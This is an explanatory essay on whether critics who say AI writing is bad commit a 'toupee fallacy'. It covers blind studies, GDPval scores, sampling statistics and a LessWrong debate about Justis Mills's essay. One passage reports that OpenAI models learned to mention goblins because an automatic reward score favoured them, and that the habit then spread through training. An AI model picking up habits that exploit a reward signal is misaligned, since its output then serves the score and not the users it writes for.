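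A more recent experiment compared AI with weaker human writing and found little difference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction from an online forum, with 100 written by five models. People rated the unlabelled stories out of 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The AI stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. With 11 comparisons, one or two differences that large could also arise by chance, so the safest conclusion is that readers found the two sets about equally good.

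The same experiment shows why an AI judge is a poor substitute for people in this kind of test. The researchers gave a language model the same unlabelled stories, and it scored the AI ones higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. Its surprise scores for the human stories had almost no relation to how surprising people found those stories.

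Removing the labels may not hide the source from an AI judge. Desai and colleagues found that leading models can often name the laboratory behind an AI text and sometimes the author of a human one. One model identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar. Tutone's judge favoured the AI stories, perhaps because it recognised them or because it preferred the kind of prose that models write. A benchmark that relies on such a judge could overrate AI as badly as a reader who notices only failures underrates it.

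Popular quizzes have their own selection effects. In March 2026 the *New York Times* published one in which readers chose between human and AI passages. According to *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, the newspaper had asked an AI to pick a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. The AI had therefore chosen the human passages, and the blogger didn't think all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expected longer ones to favour human writers for now. The quiz also had only five pairs, and someone who tossed a coin for each would favour either the humans or the AI at least four times on 38% of attempts, so a reader's score is weak evidence of their taste.

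### GDPval and professional work

Most people who use AI at work want a usable spreadsheet or report. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes a test that OpenAI built for this kind of work. The test covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mostly of digital work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, editors and film producers.

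Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. One task is to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. In 2025 the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human expert or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers reported that a competitor's model did best, which is some reason to trust the grading.

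Scores have since risen fast. The GDPval team's 2026 conference poster puts the top model at about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count a tie as a success for the model, so a score of 50% isn't quite parity. If a model and the professionals each won 40% of comparisons and tied on the rest, the model would score 60%. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, because the professionals won only 15.1% of comparisons outright. Ties would have to make up about 70% of all comparisons for GPT-5.5 to have won no more often than they did.

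The main published results include no newer score against professionals. By July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) was reporting results from a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, which ranks models against each other with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale means Sol should win about 81% of their comparisons. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, although two other models were within the margin of error. The newest models have very probably pulled further ahead of the professionals, but an Elo rating against other models can't show by how much.

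GDPval has weaknesses as a blind test. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from files but left the style and content unchanged, so graders could sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. People tend to mark work down when they think AI made it, so the models might have scored higher if the graders had never guessed. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so for many pairs, which piece of work was better was a matter of opinion.

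The choice of tasks probably favours the models more. Every task comes with full instructions and all the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the job is. The models did worse when given less context. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. A score of 84.9% therefore doesn't mean that a model could do 85% of a lawyer's job. The score also doesn't show how bad the failures were, because a comparison lost over an ugly slide counts the same as one lost over an invented figure.

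### Random samples of a model's output

Like the art test, GDPval hid the labels, but its graders also saw all three of a model's attempts at each task, including the poor ones. Its scores therefore measure reliability, at least for those tasks and instructions.

The same method could test the hiring manager's claim that chatbots write bad cover letters. A researcher would collect 60 real job advertisements with matching CVs, give each pair to one model with the same prompt, and keep the first response. Recruiters would then grade all 60. A refusal or a blank page would count as a failure, because dropping it would make the sample selective again.

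If none of the 60 letters was worth shortlisting, the model's success rate with that prompt would probably be below 5%. A model that succeeded exactly 5% of the time would have a 4.6% chance of failing 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰). As a shortcut, when there are no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the highest plausible success rate.

Sixty failures wouldn't prove that the model can't write a good letter. If it succeeded 1% of the time, a batch of 60 would contain no good letter 55% of the time, and a single good letter in a later batch would show that the model can write one. A better prompt might also raise the success rate. In the GDPval experiments, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made had stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to check its work carefully eliminated them, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

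The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, four attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time. When a company reports the best of four, the result is useful to a customer who can run four attempts and tell which is best. It is misleading only if readers take it for the result of a single attempt.

None of this would measure typical output. To measure that, the researcher would need a random sample of the letters people actually sent and a dependable way to tell which of them involved AI.

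### Secret audits

A secret audit can measure how often people recognise AI work when they haven't been warned about it, and how good they think it is. In the University of Reading experiment, markers flagged only 4 of GPT-4's 63 exam scripts and gave most of the others better grades than students got. The sample is small, so the true share that markers would flag could plausibly be anything from 2% to 15%, assuming the scripts were independent.

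Audits are the most realistic of the three designs but the hardest to generalise from. The experimenters decide what to ask the model and how much to edit, and a student who chose the best of five answers might do better. The result also comes from one institution and its markers. Audits deceive people and take up their time, so researchers need permission that many employers and universities may be unwilling to give.

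To test the toupee fallacy directly, researchers could have judges grade AI texts as good or bad, then plant the texts among what other readers see and compare how often those readers recognise the good and bad ones as AI-written. If readers recognised 20% of the bad texts and 10% of the good ones, researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How large a sample has to be

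In a blind comparison with 200 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points when the two sides are evenly matched. If judges preferred the AI work in 110 of the 200 pairs, or 55%, the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 62%, so the test wouldn't show that people prefer the AI work. Researchers would need 800 pairs to halve the margin.

Judging the same work several times adds less information than judging new works. GDPval's design gives 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of 220 tasks. The margin of error would be about 2 points if all the comparisons were independent, and nearly 7 points if the nine comparisons for each task always agreed and so counted as one. The real figure is somewhere between the two.

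Grading even a modest fixed sample is far more informative than relying on a reader's memory of what they noticed. Suppose a reader sees 60 AI texts, 40 of them good. A judge who graded all 60 would find about 40 good ones. But a reader with only a 5% chance of recognising each good text as AI has a 13% chance of noticing none of the 40 (0.95^40), and could then honestly say they had never seen a good one.

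If a reader recognised 5% of the good AI texts they saw, they would have to see at least 59 before the chance of noticing none fell below 5%. If they recognised only 1%, they would have to see at least 299.

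## When the charge of toupee fallacy is fair

A person who dismisses AI writing because of the examples they have noticed is relying on an argument like this:

1. I have come across a lot of AI writing.
2. The AI writing I recognised was poor.
3. I am as likely to recognise good AI writing as bad.
4. So AI writing is poor.

Critics who conclude that AI writes badly from the examples they notice assume, usually without saying so, that they would recognise good AI writing as readily as bad. To charge them with the toupee fallacy is to deny this assumption. If the charge is right, their conclusion loses its support but may still be true. Someone who replies "toupee fallacy, so AI writes well" makes a new mistake, because they know no more about the unnoticed texts than the critic does.

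The critic may also have mistaken some human writing for AI writing, or marked texts down because they suspected AI wrote them. Both are fair objections, but they would apply even to a reader who recognised good and bad AI texts equally often, so they aren't the toupee fallacy.

Anyone making the charge needs some reason to think that the critic notices bad AI writing more readily than good AI writing. The few studies that measured both mostly found such a gap, though it was sometimes small. In one experiment, however, teachers were better at spotting good AI essays than poor ones.

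### The exchange on LessWrong

In March 2026 the editor Justis Mills posted *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* on LessWrong. "If you use AI to write something, people will know," he warned, or at least attentive readers will, and most of those will think less of you. He normally takes clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, but a model can write clearly about a muddled idea, so he stops reading when a text seems AI-written. He also stops because he finds AI prose tedious, with too much framing and lists padded with pointless items.

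A commenter on the essay replied that hardly anything Mills read could change his mind. Mills would take good AI text without the usual tells for a person's work, and he would blame AI when a person's writing had those tells. He could learn something only by forming an opinion of a text and then finding out who wrote it, and the commenter asked how often that happens.

Mills's habit of stopping early adds to the problem. He accepted that an AI text might contain careful thinking, but said it wasn't worth checking. Stopping early may be a sensible use of his time, but it means he never finished many of the AI texts he remembers as poor.

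Mills thought the commenter was disputing that AI prose is a slog. He said he would be happy to be wrong about a text: "If you can fool me, we both win." But he kept seeing bad AI writing from people who didn't realise it was bad. He thought the cause was more likely to be the way companies had developed language models, or users' lack of skill, than anything fundamental to the models. He compared his advice to telling people not to go cave diving. Experts will know they can ignore it, but "don't, unless you're good at it" doesn't help amateurs who think they are good.

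The commenter then explained that they were disputing the claim that people will know, and that they didn't necessarily disagree with the advice. So the two had been discussing different claims for much of the exchange. Mills's misreading was understandable, because the commenter had begun by talking about the belief that AI writing is bad.

The charge was fair against Mills's claim that people will know when a text is AI-written. He could not find out how many AI texts attentive readers miss. He could also have protected the claim by saying that anyone who missed one wasn't paying attention, and he admitted that the phrase was "a heck of a sleight of hand".

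His advice is harder to dismiss, because part of the case for it doesn't depend on whether people can recognize AI writing. Someone who lets a model write the draft may never discover that their idea is muddled, even if no reader notices the AI. Mills once had Claude write an abstract for a paper he was editing, and thought it looked good. When he rewrote it from scratch, he saw that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and stressed points that weren't important. He knew Claude had written it, so the toupee fallacy can't explain his judgment, although it was only one abstract.

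The cave-diving comparison is weaker, because it assumes that skilled users are rare. Suppose 100 people use AI to write posts, and 30 of them put readers off without realising it. Advice to stop would help those 30 and slow the other 70 down. It might still be good advice, since losing readers can be worse than spending an extra hour on a draft. But Mills would see about the same 30 bad posts whether there were 5 skilled users or 500, and with 500 the case for telling everyone to stop is much weaker. He conceded that skilled users might "far outnumber" the others, and said his doubt about this was perhaps a "stuck prior", a belief that new evidence no longer shifts.

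He also said he was waiting for the day when most of the AI writing he sees isn't a slog. If he can't tell when good writing is by an AI, he may always think most AI writing is a slog, however much the models improve.

Writers could help by saying when they have used AI. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), which answered Mills that same month, names Claude as co-author. Readers can count such a text as AI-assisted whether it is good or bad. But another commenter under Mills's essay, who recommends disclosure, expects most people to skip any text that discloses AI use.

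### How critics can answer

Many critics of AI prose are also heavy users, who know that a text is AI-made because they asked for it. Their sample doesn't depend on spotting AI text, so their experience is a good answer to the charge. It also lets them judge AI one task at a time. Another commenter in the same thread lets Claude write technical specifications and most of the text of research papers, but not blog essays or book chapters, which are meant to express the commenter's own ideas.

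Heavy users' experience applies mainly to their own models, prompts and tasks. They may also judge AI output too generously. Buckenham suggests in a blog post that AI text you asked for looks right because your mind fills the gaps with context you already have. A colleague who receives the same text lacks that context. Mills similarly says that AI text is sometimes less tedious to read in a conversation you steer yourself, but that reading the output of someone else's conversation is rarely fun.

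One commenter suggested starting to use a model whose prose you don't know, as the commenter had done with Kimi K2.5, and tracking how well you can recognise its writing and how much you like it. If you come to dislike habits you hadn't noticed at first, the commenter thinks you have probably learned to associate them with some real lack in the writing. But you might also just be tired of them.

Some critics say that they catch nearly all AI writing. If they do, the charge hardly applies to them, and they don't need to catch all of it to show that most of it is bad. In the earlier example, a reader recognised 240 bad AI texts and 70 good ones, so 77% of the texts they recognised were bad. If those had been 65% of all the AI texts they received, at least half of all the texts would have been bad, even if every text they missed was good (0.65 × 0.77 = 0.50). But the reader recognised only 31%,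 which is too few to rule out that most of the texts were good.

Few readers know what share of AI writing they catch. A commenter who sees applications for PhD places said that almost all the letters from non-native English speakers now use the same stiff AI prose, so nobody holds it against them. A letter "well-written in a human style" stands out, the commenter said. Because this reader knows that nearly everyone uses AI, they have an almost complete sample of AI letters. But if they assume that people wrote the outstanding letters unaided, they may be leaving the best AI letters out of that sample.

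A recognition rate for one kind of AI text may not hold for another. Epoch AI tested three AI-detection programs on 297 passages that models had written from a short, plain prompt, and none of the programs missed more than 1%. The models wrote another 297 passages after being shown five samples of an author's work and asked to imitate the style. The programs missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these, and for scientific writing the figures were 24% to 29%. A person who easily spots default chatbot prose could likewise overestimate how much of the more carefully prompted work they catch, though a passage that a program misses isn't necessarily better.

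Another answer is that some tells are faults in themselves. A commenter under *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* called the AI smell "a warning sign of problems with the writing itself". A list with pointless items is a fault whoever writes it, although an em dash isn't.

This answer justifies the critic's low marks, but it also supports the charge. If people recognise AI writing by its faults, they won't recognise AI writing that lacks them. The answer works only if nearly all AI writing has the faults, and then the critic is again claiming to catch nearly all of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed that AI writing can lack these faults when they trained ChatGPT further on authors' complete works. Before the extra training, clichés explained part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages, but afterwards the researchers found no significant effect of clichés. They concluded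 that the training had reduced the faults and not just disguised them.

### When the accuser has no evidence

People who make the charge can themselves make a claim as hard to test as the toupee spotter's. *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* asserts that people notice AI writing only when somebody has done it lazily, but it gives no estimate of how much good AI writing they miss. If every bad AI text is the user's fault, and every failure to find a good one shows how well the good ones pass, then no observation could count against the claim.

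The charge is testable only if the accuser says how many good AI texts there are and how to find them. Suppose a critic has recognised 300 AI texts, all of them poor, and has read another 500 texts they took for human work. If the accuser says that half of the AI writing this critic has read is good, then at least 300 of those 500 texts must be AI-made. Somebody could pick 20 of the 500 at random and ask the writers whether AI wrote them, or run a good detector on them. If the accuser is right, about 12 or more should be AI-made. If none are, the accuser is almost certainly wrong, unless the writers lied or the detector is bad at recognising that kind of text.

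They would also need to show that the hidden texts are good. A commenter under *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* pointed to long posts on the social network X that become popular without readers seeming to notice that AI wrote them. The commenter didn't enjoy reading them, though. The person who had accused Mills of confirmation bias replied that popularity on X isn't a very useful measure of writing quality.

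An accuser can argue that the critic's evidence is weak without finding any good AI texts, but they need to find some if they also claim that good AI writing is common.

### What tells show about training

Models may still have these faults after years of development because AI companies chose to work on other things, rather than because the models can't write any better. In January 2026 users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was harder to read than the older GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another.

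OpenAI has also traced one tell to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had taught the models this personality using an automatic score that rewarded playful answers. In 76.2% of its datasets, the score tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task.

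The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI, this happened because training can carry a rewarded habit into other situations, and because the company reused some of the models' own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for further training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, so it told that model, in its coding tool, not to mention them.

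OpenAI says that one goblin in an answer could be "harmless, even charming". People objected because they kept seeing goblins in answers. Some tells are therefore faults only to readers who have seen a lot of AI text, and a newcomer might rate the same answer highly.

The goblin habit came from a training choice, but other weaknesses may be harder to fix. A company can count a word and filter it out. Rewarding a well-built plot is harder, because people disagree about what makes a plot good, and no program can check one as easily as it can check whether code runs. The extra training on authors' works cheaply removed the usual tells, which is strong evidence that style can be fixed, at least in short passages.

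So today's tells are poor evidence of what companies could train a model to write, but much better evidence of what a chatbot will write today if you ask for an essay without further instructions.

### Which claims are most exposed

The claim "I can always tell" is the most open to the charge, because the speaker doesn't notice the cases that would refute it. In 2026, the political commentator Richard Hanania tested his readers on a similar claim in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* He wrote two short opinion pieces, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT the topic and main arguments of each, and used the first version each model produced. For each piece, readers had to pick his version out of the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

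On the first piece, 67% of 613 people chose correctly. On the second, 47% of 592 did, and 38% chose Claude's. Regular readers of his work had no clear advantage. People who had been most confident beforehand did better than the rest, but only 81% of them were right on the first piece. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among older readers. On the same piece, 40% of people aged 45 or over with high confidence were right, compared with 63% of people under 30 with low confidence.

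Claude wrote a joke comparing a politician to a substitute maths teacher having a stroke, and one of Hanania's respondents decided it was "too politically incorrect and funny to be written by an AI".

These readers also had an easier task than usual, since they knew that exactly one of the three texts was human. To test someone who says they can always tell, you would mix AI and human texts in proportions they don't know. The human texts matter because a person who calls everything AI will never miss an AI text. One miss is enough to refute the claim that they can always tell, but if they claim only to recognise 95% of AI texts, a fair test could include 100 of them. Someone who really recognised 95% would catch at least 90 about 99% of the time, so a lower score would be strong evidence against the claim.

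"AI cannot write a good story" is also very vulnerable to the charge, because the speaker may have read several good AI stories and credited them to people. To test the claim, you need a story that you know AI wrote and judges who don't know that. The *New York Times* quiz of March 2026 comes fairly close, though it used short passages rather than whole stories. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a LessWrong post, reports that readers split 50–50 between an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian* and a version by Claude Opus 4.5.

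People should also decide what counts as good before they learn who wrote the story. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 trained writers who had judged imitations of famous authors without knowing which were AI-made, and had then learned that they preferred some of the AI passages. Mills's critic had asked about this rare situation, in which people form an opinion before they learn the source.

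Some of the writers changed their minds about what AI can do, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Others questioned their criteria for good writing, or decided that its purpose has more to do with the process and the writer's intention than with how well it reads. Writers can reasonably care about intention, but if they make it part of what "good" means only after preferring the AI passage, no AI story could ever refute the claim.

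"Most AI writing is bad" is less exposed to the charge because it is about typical output. Someone who overestimates the share of bad writing may still be right that it is over half. To settle the claim, researchers could take a random sample of one website's posts from one month, identify the AI ones, and have people grade all the posts without knowing which are which. Mills's critic remarked that ninety percent of everything is crap. If 90% of both the AI and the human posts were bad, the claim would be true, but we would learn little about AI from it.

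The claim "This model fails at this task in 30 of 100 trials" isn't open to the charge of toupee fallacy, provided the tester counted every trial. The tester knew which model produced each result, and a success counted as much as a failure. Someone could still object that the prompt was poor, that the tasks were unusually hard or that the grader made mistakes. Chance matters too, since a model with a true failure rate from about 21% to 40% could plausibly fail 30 times in 100. Repeating the trials would settle most of these doubts. To call the result a toupee fallacy, a critic would have to show that the tester left out some successes.
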